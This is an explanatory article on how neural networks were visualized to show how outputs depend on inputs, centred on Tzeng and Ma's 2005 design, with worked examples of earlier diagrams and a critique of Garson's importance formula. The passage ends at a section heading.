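# Visualizing neural networks to show how outputs depend on inputs: the designs of the mid-2000s and what followed

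## Why is a trained neural network called a black box?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. It takes in a list of numbers, such as a patient's test results or the counts of certain words in an email, and returns one or more numbers, such as a risk of death or a spam score. Such networks often predict well, but a user who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell how one leads to the other.

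In *Opening the Black Box*, Tzeng and Ma (2005), two computer scientists at the University of California, Davis, tried to show with pictures how a network's output depends on the data entering it. Most earlier drawings showed the network alone, but theirs also showed data passing through it, so that a user could pick an email, or a point in a brain scan, and see which inputs drove the result. People mostly chose a network's size and training settings by trial and error, and Tzeng and Ma also hoped a picture might show which parts of the network were unnecessary.

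Researchers still ask what drives a network's output. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (April 2026) ranks a network's inputs with Garson's algorithm, the 1991 formula that Tzeng and Ma adapted for their diagrams. *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features* (2024) argues that a chemist who knows why a network predicts toxicity can decide which part of a molecule to change, and that chemical regulators need predictions they can interpret. Language models, which have billions of weights, pose the same problem on a far larger scale.

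### The three-layer network

Tzeng and Ma worked with feed-forward networks, in which values pass in one direction, from input nodes through hidden nodes to output nodes. Each node holds a number called its activation. Every node connects to every node in the next layer, and each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the value passing along it. Networks at the time usually had three layers, and Ahmed (2005) found in *Artificial neural networks for diagnosis and survival prediction in colon cancer* that most biomedical studies used three-layer networks.

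Write I₁ to Iₘ for the inputs, H₁ to Hₙ for the hidden nodes and Oₖ for an output. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input i to hidden node j, and vⱼₖ the weight from hidden node j to output k. Then:

Hⱼ = f(w₁ⱼI₁ + w₂ⱼI₂ + … + wₘⱼIₘ)

Oₖ = f(v₁ₖH₁ + v₂ₖH₂ + … + vₙₖHₙ)

Each node, in other words, multiplies the incoming values by their weights, adds them up and applies a function f to the total. (Tzeng and Ma print the limits m and n the wrong way round. Many networks also add a constant to each sum, which their equations leave out.)

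For f they used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where e is about 2.718. It turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in the NASA report *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, describe it as roughly a straight line near zero that flattens out at 0 for large negative totals and at 1 for large positive ones.

Without the sigmoid f, the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and each unit increase in an input would change the output by a fixed amount. Because f is curved, the network can model nonlinear relationships and inputs that alter each other's effects, but a single number can no longer describe each input's effect on the output.

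Training finds the weights, starting from small random values. It runs an example forward through the network and compares the output with the desired answer. Back-propagation then carries the error backwards, layer by layer, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This repeats over many examples and many rounds until the error is low enough. The procedure does not favor weights that a person can understand.

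### One case worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output, and give it some invented weights. Input 1 connects to the first hidden node with weight 4 and to the second with weight 1. Input 2 connects to them with weights −2 and −4. The hidden nodes connect to the output with weights 2 and −3. Now set input 1 to 1 and input 2 to 0.5:

H₁ = f(4 × 1 − 2 × 0.5) = f(3) = 0.953

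H₂ = f(1 × 1 − 4 × 0.5) = f(−1) = 0.269

O = f(2 × 0.953 − 3 × 0.269) = f(1.10) = 0.750

If this were a spam filter with its dividing line at 0.5, the email would count as spam. Repeating the sum for other inputs gives these outputs:

| | Input 1 = 0 | Input 1 = 0.5 | Input 1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 2 = 0 | 0.378 | 0.474 | 0.443 |
| Input 2 = 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.714 | 0.750 |

Increasing input 1 from 0.5 to 1 raises the output when input 2 is 0.5 but lowers it when input 2 is 0. No single one of the six weights shows this reversal. It happens because, when input 2 is 0, the first hidden node is already near its maximum and rises only from 0.881 to 0.982. The second rises slightly more, from 0.622 to 0.731, and its larger, negative weight lowers the output.

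### What the term means

The term "black box" comes from electrical engineering. W. Ross Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes the original problem, in which an engineer is given a sealed box and has to deduce what he can about its contents by applying any voltage he likes to the input terminals and observing the output terminals. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to return it for repair or scrap it.

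Anyone who has a neural network's file can read every weight, but no single weight is enough to work out what the network does, because its effect depends on the weights after it and on the values of the other inputs. A person can work through six weights by hand, but the spam filter that Tzeng and Ma drew has 82 inputs and 100 hidden nodes, which makes 8,200 weights between the inputs and the hidden layer alone. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, complained that a typical network's behaviour is scattered incomprehensibly across its weights.

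The weights are also partly accidental. Swapping the two hidden nodes in the example, along with their connections, reorders the list of weights but leaves the output the same for every possible input. Training causes larger differences. Ahmed points out that a network's final state depends on its random starting weights and the order of the training examples, so there is no unique solution to interpret. In *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks*, a review of ecological modelling, Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan found that accuracy also varied with the starting weights, so they ran every design at least five times.

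Some writers thought the label unfair. *Using Neural Networks with Routine Health Records to Identify Suicide Risk* (2018) argues that a network is transparent in the sense that one can write it out as an equation, and that "black box" refers only to the lack of simple, meaningful rules. That is a fair description, but most users were asking for those rules. Ahmed instead defends networks by citing a theorem that a three-layer network with suitable weights can approximate practically any nonlinear function. The theorem guarantees only that such weights exist, and doesn't help users interpret the weights that training has found. Later in the same article, Ahmed includes the black-box complaint in a list of networks' disadvantages.

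### Why scientists and engineers held back

Tzeng and Ma argued that being black boxes limited the use of neural networks, because many applications in science and engineering demand analytical functions that people can understand and validate. In medicine, the established alternative was logistic regression, a statistical model that gives each variable one coefficient. *Comparison of artificial neural network and logistic regression models* (2005) counted 45,646 items on logistic regression in PubMed, the index of medical literature, against 8,015 on neural networks, and suggested that regression was popular because its parameters are interpretable and it is easy to use. The counts don't show how much of that popularity came from each of these reasons and how much from habit. Ahmed adds that a regression model gives the relative importance of each variable, which can help doctors drop unnecessary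 tests, and that both physician and patient need a high level of trust in a prediction before they base a treatment on it.

There was also a purely scientific worry that a network might predict well for the wrong reasons. Kingston, Maier and Lambert tested this with artificial data in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*. They generated a time series in which each value depended on three earlier values (those 1, 4 and 9 steps back) plus random noise, and trained two networks on it. The first had only the three correct inputs and no hidden nodes, and its weights came close to the true coefficients. The second had fifteen inputs and two hidden nodes. When the researchers added up the products of the weights along each input's paths through this network, the largest totals by far belonged to the values 12 and 13 steps back, which were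 not used to generate the series. Yet the two networks had almost the same error, 0.544 for the first and 0.542 for the second, and their outputs nearly overlapped on a plot.

A weakness of the experiment is that Kingston and colleagues measured those errors against the noisy series, where superfluous inputs can help a network fit the noise. A comparison with noise-free data might have shown whether this happened, but field scientists rarely have such data. A model can also perform much worse on new data than on the data used to train it. Özesmi and colleagues report a model that scored 0.746 on its training data, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A statistical correction for over-optimism lowered the score to 0.663, and the model scored 0.511 on an independent data set.

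The objection was even stronger for systems in which a mistake could kill someone. Kurd and Kelly, at the University of York, observed that safety-critical systems confined neural networks to advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing argument that the networks were safe. Such an argument has to identify the hazards in a system and show how its designers have controlled them. Good test scores do not do this, and engineers who could not see a network's inner behaviour could not tell which hazards they had missed. NASA, which was developing networks for adaptive flight control, relied instead on a long list of checks, most of which did not require seeing inside the network. Mackall and colleagues told engineers to fix the weights after training, confirm that the outputs stayed within acceptable ranges, look for unexpected jumps between the points used in training, and finish with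 a piloted evaluation.

### Three questions a picture might answer

People who called a network a black box did not all want the same thing explained. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, describe the complaint among ecologists as one about the contributions of the input variables. Kurd and Kelly wanted to know what went on inside. It helps to keep three questions apart:

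- Which inputs matter? The answer is a ranking, or a share of importance for each input.
- How does the output change as an input changes? The answer is a curve, or several curves if the other inputs alter its shape.
- By what inner steps does the network get from the inputs to the output? The answer is a path through the hidden nodes.

The small network above shows how far the answers can differ. Input 2 matters more across the table. Moving it from 0 to 0.5 changes the output by between 0.17 and 0.31, while moving input 1 from 0 to 1 changes it by 0.07 or 0.21. This ranking is correct for those values, but it doesn't show that increasing input 1 can either raise or lower the output. Two curves for input 1, one for each value of input 2, would show the reversal but not explain it. Explaining it requires looking at the hidden nodes, where the first node is nearing the limit of its output.

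Özesmi and colleagues recommend tools of all three kinds to ecologists. They calculate each input's relevance from the squared weights. They plot the output against one input while holding the others constant at low, then middle, then high values, because the level affects the result. They also draw the network itself, with thicker lines for larger weights, but find these diagrams too complicated to be useful with 20 or more variables.

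An observer can answer the first two questions from outside the network, by changing inputs and watching the output, as Ashby's engineer would. Answering the third requires access to the network's interior. Kurd and Kelly made nearly the same distinction between "pedagogical" methods, which study outputs for chosen inputs, and "decompositional" methods, which analyse individual nodes and weights. They judged pedagogical methods insufficient for showing that a network performs the function its designers intended.

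### Information visualization

Tzeng and Ma's tools came from information visualization, the field that maps abstract data to position, size, colour and line width so that people can find patterns by eye. In *The Value of Information Visualization*, Fekete, van Wijk and colleagues credit Card, Mackinlay and Shneiderman with the most widely accepted definition: "computer-supported, interactive visual representations of data to amplify cognition". IEEE's *Information Visualization* contrasts the field with scientific visualization, which renders physical things such as fluid flows and molecules. Unlike a brain scan, a table of weights has no shape of its own, so the designer must decide where each node goes and what each line's width and colour stand for.

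The case for drawing such data is based on how people see. Fekete and colleagues give the example of a spreadsheet listing each US state's average income and share of people with a college degree. A reader can find the richest state in a few seconds, but finding out whether income and education go together is much harder. A scatterplot shows at once that they do, and that Nevada and Utah depart from the trend. The eye picks out some features, including colour, line width and line length, before any deliberate search, but only within limits. With more than about seven colours in a picture, for instance, the viewer has to go back to scanning item by item.

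Fekete and colleagues recommend visualization especially for people who do not yet know what to ask of their data. Someone with a precise question may do better to query a database. They also caution that a visible pattern only suggests that there might be a structure in the data, which the viewer can then examine more closely. Neural networks call for even more caution, because a pattern among the lines may reflect the designer's choice of what to draw or the random weights from which training started.

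## How were neural networks drawn before 2005, and what did the drawings leave out?

By the early 1990s researchers had devised several ways to draw a neural network, which Craven and Shavlik (1992) surveyed in *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*. Some designs show the weights, some show which inputs switch a node on, and some show how the weights change during training. The designs are easiest to compare on one small network.

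### The exclusive-or network

The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It became a standard test case after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969). As the online demonstration *mlp explorer* explains, no straight line can separate the two input pairs that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. A network without hidden nodes can separate inputs only with a single straight line, so it cannot compute the function.

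The example network below needs only two hidden nodes, and its weights are invented. Both inputs connect to both hidden nodes with weight 6. Each node also adds a constant, its bias, to the sum of its weighted inputs. The OR node has a bias of −3, so a single input of 1 turns it on. The AND node has a bias of −9, so it turns on only when both inputs are 1. The OR node connects to the output with weight 8 and the AND node with weight −8. The output has a bias of −4.

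| Input 1 | Input 2 | OR node | AND node | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

### Hinton diagrams

A Hinton diagram draws every weight as a box. Streeter (2000), then an undergraduate at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, reviewed this and other designs before building his own drawing program, *NVIS*. His chapter *Preliminary Research* describes the version in Craven and Shavlik's survey, in which each hidden or output node has its own panel. The lowest level of the panel holds the weights from the inputs, the middle level holds weights to or from hidden nodes, and the top level holds weights to the output. Each box is white for a positive weight or black for a negative one, and its area is proportional to the size of the weight.

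The exclusive-or network would need three panels. The OR node's panel has two white boxes of area 6 at the bottom and a white box of area 8 at the top. The AND node's panel is the same except that its top box is black. The output's panel has one white and one black box, both of area 8, in the middle. No lines join the panels, so the reader has to work out that the white box at the top of the OR node's panel and the white box in the output's panel are the same weight. The three levels also have no place for the biases, which are the only reason the two hidden nodes respond differently.

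Streeter found the diagram compact and useful for seeing what a single node does, but poor at showing how the nodes interact. Tzeng and Ma describe it as a matrix that represents the network's topology, but readers can see the topology only if they have memorized what each position means. Streeter also objected to showing weights by area, which people judge less accurately than length or angle. A weight of 8 is a third larger than a weight of 6, but the side of its box is only about 15% longer.

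### Bond and trajectory diagrams

Wejchert and Tesauro, at IBM Research, wanted to show a network's weights and connections in one picture. *Neural Network Visualization* introduced their bond diagram, which draws each node as a circle, with triangles pointing from it towards the nodes it connects to. A triangle's length shows the size of the weight, and its colour shows the sign, red for positive and blue for negative. A circle's area shows the node's threshold, the total its inputs have to exceed (the bias with its sign reversed).

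The bond diagram of the exclusive-or network has five circles. Two red triangles of length 6 point from each input, one to each hidden node. A red triangle of length 8 points from the OR node to the output, and a blue one of the same length points from the AND node to the output. The AND node's circle has three times the area of the OR node's. A reader can now see that both hidden nodes receive the same signals, that the AND node needs more of them to turn on, and that the two nodes push the output in opposite directions.

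The reader can't easily check whether one input is enough to turn a node on, because that means comparing a weight of 6, drawn as a length, with a threshold of 3 or 9, drawn as an area. Streeter made this criticism, and Gauntt (2009), in *Survey of Implementation and Visualization of Neural Networks*, credits it to Craven's survey as well. Streeter's larger complaint was that a bond diagram doesn't show the network's activity for a particular case. The drawing is the same whether the inputs are 0 and 1 or 1 and 1, so the reader has to do the sums to find out what the network does with either.

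The diagrams were still informative for networks small enough to read. Wejchert and Tesauro trained one network to detect whether more than half of its inputs were on. Its bond diagram showed nearly equal positive weights and one large threshold, which is how a person would design such a network. Another network, with six inputs and two hidden nodes, had to recognize patterns that were symmetric about the centre. Its weights were strongest for the outermost pair of inputs and weaker for the other pairs. This arrangement makes sense because equal weights of opposite sign cancel when the two inputs in a pair match. Giving each pair a different strength helps stop a mismatch in one pair from cancelling a mismatch in another.

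Wejchert and Tesauro also animated the bond diagram during training. They saw that the signs of the weights into the hidden nodes settled early, and that later training mostly adjusted their relative sizes. To follow this more closely, they added the trajectory diagram, which reduces all the weights entering a node to a single dot. Each weight gets its own direction, like a spoke of a wheel. The program draws each weight as an arrow along its spoke, adds the arrows and puts a dot at the tip of the resulting arrow, coloured by the network's error. As training proceeds, the dots form a path.

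However, different sets of weights can land on the same dot. With three evenly spaced spokes, for example, weights of 1, 1 and 1 end at the centre of the wheel, and so do weights of 5, 5 and 5. The paths still helped to diagnose failed training runs on the symmetry problem. When training succeeded, the paths of the two hidden nodes either matched or mirrored each other. When it failed, one node usually followed a normal path while the other took a completely different one from early in training, because its weights had the wrong signs and the algorithm could not correct them. Wejchert and Tesauro suggested starting the weights in the right directions, but did not report trying it.

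Their networks were tiny, and they left networks with thousands of nodes to future work. The graphics were too slow for interactive use beyond about 30 weights on an ordinary workstation.

### Hyperplane diagrams and response-function plots

A hyperplane diagram shows the effect of the weights but not the weights themselves. Each input is an axis, each example is a point, and each hidden node is a line along which its activation is 0.5. The node is mostly on to one side of the line and mostly off to the other. In the exclusive-or network, the OR node's line crosses both axes at 0.5 and the AND node's line crosses both at 1.5. The two examples that should give 1 lie between the lines, and the other two lie outside them. Pratt and Nicodemus, whose tool Gauntt describes, animated the lines so users could watch them move into place during training.

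This shows what each hidden node does far more clearly than any arrangement of boxes or triangles. But the lines alone do not show what the output is in each region, since that depends on the weights leaving the hidden nodes. The method also works directly only for very few inputs. With three inputs the line becomes a plane, as *Representing the Input Space at the Hidden Units* points out, and with more than three it cannot be drawn without first reducing the number of dimensions. Gauntt suggests using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which the data vary most.

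Response-function plots, which Gauntt traces to work by Lang in the late 1980s, use the same two axes but shade every point by a node's activation. For the output of the exclusive-or network, the plot is a bright diagonal band between two dark corners. Unlike a line, the shading shows how sharply a node switches, and it also covers inputs that never occurred in training. *Plotting*, from the documentation of the software library Conx, gives values for a trained exclusive-or network: about 0.07 when both inputs are 0, 0.10 when both are 1, and 0.92 when both are 0.5. Exclusive-or has no correct answer for two halves, but the network outputs nearly 1, which a user who looked only at the four training examples would not see.

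Each plot shows two inputs, so the user has to fix the values of all the others. A network with ten inputs has 45 pairs to plot, and each plot may look different when the fixed values change.

### Lines of different thickness

Ecologists mostly kept the familiar layout of circles and lines. In their neural interpretation diagram, a line's thickness shows the size of a weight and its shade shows the sign, usually black for positive and grey for negative. If the two lines connecting an input to the output through a hidden node have the same shade, increasing the input raises the output through that path, and if the shades differ, it lowers the output.

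In the exclusive-or network, each input has one path that raises the output, through the OR node, and one that lowers it, through the AND node. The diagram correctly shows both effects, but which is larger depends on the value of the other input, which the diagram does not contain.

A hidden node also has no name, so it is hard to say what a thick line into it means. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) drew heavily weighted links as thick lines too in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, but their networks started from rules written by people. Craven and Shavlik argued that such networks are easier to interpret because a reader can relate them to the rules. That helps only where someone already has approximately correct rules.

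### NVIS

Streeter also looked at five programs available around 2000. Only one, EasyNN, showed the activity of the nodes for a particular example, using small bar graphs inside each node. He thought it the best of the five, but the bar graphs needed large nodes, which would not fit in a layer with many nodes. He also disliked its use of line thickness to show weights, because thick lines soon cover one another and leave little room to distinguish a large weight from a very large one.

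The program that Streeter, Ward and Alvarez (2001) presented in *NVIS* draws each weight as a coloured segment that starts at one node and points towards the next. According to Streeter's *Program Implementation*, a larger weight gives a longer and brighter segment, cyan for positive and red for negative. A white circle inside each node grows with its activation. The user can scroll through the examples and watch the circles change, click on a node to read its values, or drag the end of a segment to change the weight. Unlike a bond diagram, the program can show how activations change with the inputs. In the exclusive-or network, changing the inputs from 0 and 1 to 1 and 1 would make the AND node's circle grow from a dot to nearly its full size and the output's circle shrink.

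Large networks remained a problem. Before NVIS, Streeter had built a prototype that drew Hopfield networks, in which every node connects to every other, with the nodes in a circle. He drew networks of 15, 30 and 60 nodes and presented the drawings as an example of poor scalability. The number of connections roughly quadruples each time the number of nodes doubles, from 105 at 15 nodes to 435 at 30 and 1,770 at 60. He didn't measure how well anyone could read the three drawings, and a feed-forward network of 60 nodes would have fewer lines. But *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations* (2022) describes node-link diagrams in general as easy to understand, though prone to clutter as networks become larger and denser.

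NVIS could also fit many networks into one window by drawing each layer of weights as a grid of coloured squares, with a row for each sending node, a column for each receiving node, and no lines to tangle. Streeter noted that multiplying the grids together gives the overall effect of each input on the output if one ignores the activation functions, though he doubted that most people could do this in their heads. Ignoring those functions can be seriously misleading. For the exclusive-or network, the product is 6 × 8 − 6 × 8 = 0 for both inputs, even though the output depends entirely on them.

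Streeter's *Results* describes how a bug in his drawing code misled him. He had trained a network with five hidden nodes to tell whether a four-digit binary number contained an odd number of ones. The drawing showed two of the weights into the output as zero, so he removed two hidden nodes, and the new network trained faster. He then removed another node that appeared unused, and training became faster again. The weights were not actually zero, and he attributed the faster training to coincidence. After fixing the bug, he tried removing nodes whose weights really were near zero, and got no decisive results.

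### Missing data and misleading lines

Tzeng and Ma objected that earlier drawings left out the data. That is only partly true of NVIS, whose circles changed with each example while its lines stayed the same. Włodzisław Duch's more recent pictures showed the activity of the nodes but left out the connections.

Without the data, a reader can't tell that a thick line contributes nothing when its input is 0. The thickness also depends on the units of measurement. A network that receives incomes in thousands of dollars needs a weight 1,000 times larger than one that receives them in dollars to produce the same effect. A reader comparing the income and age lines could therefore draw opposite conclusions about which input matters more from two networks that behave identically.

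They also objected to reading the lines from the inputs without considering the lines from the hidden nodes to the output. Suppose input A connects to a hidden node with weight 10, and that node connects to the output with weight 0.1. Input B connects to another hidden node with weight 2, and that node connects to the output with weight 3. The line from A is five times as thick as the line from B. But if the hidden nodes have no bias, raising A from 0 to 1 adds only 0.05 to the output's total, while raising B the same amount adds 1.14.

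Tzeng and Ma directed this criticism at NVIS in particular, and one of Streeter's own examples shows why. He had trained a network to predict Boston house prices from 13 inputs. The segments leaving the crime-rate input were all negative and those leaving the number of rooms were all positive, so he concluded that crime lowers prices and extra rooms raise them. Streeter acknowledged that he could read the signs this way only because all but one of the later weights were positive, and that other networks were harder to analyse. But he also ranked the inputs by the strength of their first segments, judging the pupil-teacher ratio more important than the property-tax rate. Positive later weights do not justify that ranking, because they can still differ greatly in size.

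## How did Tzeng and Ma draw the path from input data to output?

Tzeng and Ma kept the familiar circles and lines, but their program redraws them to show how the network handles data that the user selects. The program has one view of the data and one of the network, and the user makes the selection in the data view.

They called this dual-space interaction. Software for displaying medical scans already had linked views of this kind. In *An Intelligent System Approach to Higher-Dimensional Classification of Volume Data*, Tzeng, Lum and Ma (2005) credit Kniss and colleagues with a tool in which the user marks a region of a scan and immediately sees the matching region among the settings that control its colours and opacity. Tzeng and Ma replaced those settings with a neural network.

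### Selecting one data point

Their main example is a network that finds the brain in a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of a head. The scan consists of small cubes called voxels, each with a brightness value. The region near the skull has values similar to the brain's, so brightness alone is not enough to find the brain. The network therefore receives 11 numbers for each voxel: its brightness, its gradient magnitude (how sharply the brightness changes there), the brightness of its six neighbours, and its x, y and z position.

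The user trains the network by painting on a few slices of the scan, with one colour for the brain and another for everything else. For each voxel, the trained network returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be brain. More inputs make this slower, so Tzeng and colleagues let the user remove inputs that contribute nothing to the result, but the user needs a way to identify them.

To draw the network for one voxel, the program works as follows:

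1. The user points a probe at a voxel in a slice of the scan.
2. The program feeds that voxel's 11 numbers into the network and calculates the values of the hidden nodes and the output.
3. It colours the input and output nodes by their values, from blue for low values through yellow to pink for high ones.
4. It draws lines from the inputs to the hidden nodes, with wider lines for more important connections.

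The output node is pink if the network classifies the voxel as brain, blue if it does not, and yellow if the classification is uncertain.

The lines between the inputs and the hidden nodes get most of the attention, because the inputs are quantities the user already knows. To avoid the problem they had found in NVIS, Tzeng and Ma multiplied each weight into a hidden node by the weight from that node to the output. In the earlier example, A's weights of 10 and 0.1 give a product of 1, and B's weights of 2 and 3 give 6. If width is proportional to the product, B's line is now six times as wide as A's.

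This rule can't fully explain how the lines were drawn, though. Weights do not change from one voxel to the next, so a width based only on weights would give every voxel the same lines. Yet Tzeng and Ma show two voxels with different sets of visible lines. They don't make clear whether the two pictures show the same network. They call the second picture "another neural network", but then say that the trained network is the same and that different inputs make it behave differently.

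If the network is the same, the width must also depend on the voxel's values, and the obvious way to include them is to multiply the two weights by the input value. For example, with A at 1 and B at 0.1, the results are 1 and 0.6, and A's line becomes the wider one. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the same step for a related measure, the connection-weight sum. The sum uses only weights, so it is the same for all data. Multiplying it by the input values makes it specific to one data point.

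### Selecting a set of data points

The user can also select a region of a scan, a group of emails or a whole data set. The diagram then has to summarize many values, so several of its parts change meaning.

| Part of the diagram | One data point | A set of data points |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of an input node | Its value | Mean and standard deviation of its values |
| Size of an input node | Not specified | The input's share of importance |
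| Size of a hidden node | Not specified | Its share of the hidden nodes' total activation |
| Width of a line from an input to a hidden node | Product of the weights into and out of the hidden node | The input's share of all contributions through that hidden node |

The program calculates importance from the mean of each input, which makes sense only if the selected data points are similar. To warn the user when the points are not similar, Tzeng and Ma added the standard deviation, which measures how far values spread around the mean. Suppose the inputs were word counts. A word that appears twice in each of ten emails has a mean of 2, and so does a word that appears 20 times in one email and never in the other nine. The standard deviation is 0 for the first word and about 6.3 for the second.

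The colour rule is inconsistent with its legend. Under the rule, red increases with the mean and green increases as the standard deviation falls, so an input with a high mean and a low standard deviation should be yellow, but the legend shows it as red. The legend would match the rule if green increased with the standard deviation instead.

Even the brain network has 220 lines when it has 20 hidden nodes, so the program hides every line whose importance is below a threshold. Tzeng and Ma don't give the threshold's value, but one that suits the brain network could hide nearly every line in the spam filter. The shares at each hidden node add up to 100%, so the average line has a share of about 9% in the brain network, which has 11 inputs, and about 1.2% in the spam filter, which has 82. An input with no visible lines may still matter if it has many weak connections that add up.

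Tzeng and Ma first drew the spam filter with the inputs at the bottom, the hidden nodes in the middle and the output at the top, but found the drawing cluttered even with the weak lines hidden. They then moved the input nodes to a separate panel, keeping their sizes and colours, and ordered them from left to right by how often each word appears in the selected spam. A large node on the right represents a word that is common in that spam and, according to the formula, important to the network.

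The panel is much easier to read and can help a user find out which inputs matter. But it contains no lines or hidden nodes, so it can't show how the network gets from those inputs to its output.

### Garson's formula

The sizes of the input nodes and the widths of the lines come from Garson's formula, which measures importance using only the network's weights. Importance can also be measured by changing a single input and watching the output, or by adding or removing inputs and measuring the change in error. Tzeng and Ma considered both methods computationally intensive because the network has to be recalculated many times.

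Write wᵢⱼ for the weight from input i to hidden node j, and wⱼₒ for the weight from hidden node j to output o. The calculation has four steps:

cᵢⱼₒ = wᵢⱼ × wⱼₒ

rᵢⱼₒ = |cᵢⱼₒ| / Σₖ |cₖⱼₒ|

Sᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼₒ

RIᵢ = Sᵢ / Σₖ Sₖ

The first step multiplies the two weights along a path to get the contribution of input i through hidden node j. The second drops the signs and divides each contribution by the total for all inputs through the same hidden node. The result is the input's share at that node, which sets the width of the line. The third step adds up each input's shares over all the hidden nodes, and the fourth converts these totals into percentages, which set the sizes of the input nodes.

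A network with two inputs and two hidden nodes is enough to test the formula. The weights here are invented:

| | Hidden node 1 | Hidden node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from input A | 4 | 1 |
| Weight from input B | 1 | 4 |
| Weight to the output | 0.1 | 5 |
| Contribution of A | 0.4 | 5 |
| Contribution of B | 0.1 | 20 |
| Share of A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each input's shares add up to 1, so the formula gives both inputs an importance of 50%. This can't be right, because input A acts mainly through the first hidden node, which hardly affects the output, while input B acts mainly through the second, whose outgoing weight is 50 times larger. If the nodes have no biases, raising A from 0 to 1 while B is 0 adds about 1.2 to the output's total (the number that goes into its sigmoid), and doing the same with B while A is 0 adds about 2.4.

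The problem is in the second step. Every contribution through hidden node j contains the same outgoing weight, so that weight appears both above and below the division sign and cancels:

rᵢⱼₒ = |wᵢⱼ| × |wⱼₒ| / (|wⱼₒ| × Σₖ |wₖⱼ|) = |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|

The outgoing weight therefore has no effect on the score. Each input would still get 50% if the weight changed from 0.1 to 1,000. The one exception is a weight of exactly 0, because the formula then divides zero by zero and gives no answer. An input's importance is the average of its shares across the hidden nodes, so every hidden node counts equally, however little it affects the output.

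This brings back the problem that Tzeng and Ma criticised in NVIS. Their rule for a single data point uses the products, so the line from B to the second hidden node would be 50 times as wide as the line from A to the first. Their rule for a set of data uses the shares, which makes those two lines equally wide. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would hide the other two lines, and the user would see two separate paths that look equally important.

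### The two versions in use

There is a simple way to keep the outgoing weights, which is to work out the shares first and multiply afterwards:

Sᵢ = Σⱼ (|wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|) × |wⱼₒ|

In the example, A's total becomes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.08 and B's becomes 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.02, so their importances are about 21% and 79%. The order is right, but the percentages overstate B's advantage in the test above, partly because B pushes the second hidden node close to its maximum.

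Researchers use both versions under Garson's name. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, credit Garson himself with the version that keeps the outgoing weights, and say that his method places more emphasis on them. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, also keep them. So does *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution*, but it prints them without the absolute-value signs, which may be a misprint. If the outgoing weights in the example were −3 and 5, that formula would give A an importance of −70% and B 170%.

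Kingston and colleagues print the same four steps as Tzeng and Ma. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021), which forecasts radon levels in an underground laboratory, condenses the steps into one line, but the outgoing weight still cancels. *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites* omits the outgoing weights from the start, which gives the same scores but makes the omission visible.

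The cancelling version is also used in *NeuralNetTools* (Beck, 2022), a package for the statistical programming language R. The code in *R/NeuralNetTools_gar.R* multiplies the incoming weights by the outgoing ones, then divides each hidden node's results by their sum, which cancels the outgoing weights. CRAN, the archive that distributes the package, describes the function as using all the weights that connect an input through the hidden layer to the output, so a user who read only this description would have no reason to suspect that the outgoing weights don't affect the result.

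The choice can change the answer in a real network. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, trained a network with three inputs and six hidden nodes to predict how fast a pair of enzymes removes dye from water. They applied both versions to the same weights:

| Input | Outgoing weights cancel | Outgoing weights kept |
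|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the two enzymes | 20.94% | 54.99% |
| Concentration of dye | 52.33% | 37.83% |
| Concentration of product | 26.73% | 7.19% |

The enzyme ratio ranks last under the cancelling version of the formula and first under the other because of one hidden node. In the weights that Ding and colleagues published, this node has an outgoing weight of 12.8, about 90% of the total for all six hidden nodes when signs are ignored, and the enzyme ratio has a 60% share of the weights into it. The cancelling version counts all six nodes equally. Ding and colleagues call that version the original and the other a modification, while Mak and Blanning say the reverse. Ding and colleagues reported the enzyme ratio as the most influential factor, but would have reported the dye concentration if they had used only the cancelling version.

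The difference is even clearer when a network has more than one output. Luo and colleagues trained a network with six inputs and two outputs to predict the content of glucose and of phenolic compounds in treated corn stalks and leaves. An input could matter for one output and hardly at all for the other. But the cancelling version would rank the inputs the same way for both, because the outputs share hidden nodes and incoming weights and differ only in their outgoing weights.

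Tzeng and Ma's program may have used a different formula from the one they printed. They wrote that the weights in both layers matter, and a programmer following that explanation could easily have kept the outgoing weights in the calculation. If so, their pictures would be more reliable than pictures drawn with the printed formula.

Neither version shows whether an input raises or lowers the output, because both use absolute values. Tzeng and Ma mention this limitation when they describe Garson's method. The ecologists' diagrams showed the sign by the shade of each line, but the widths and node sizes in Tzeng and Ma's design do not show it.

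### Dividing by the mean

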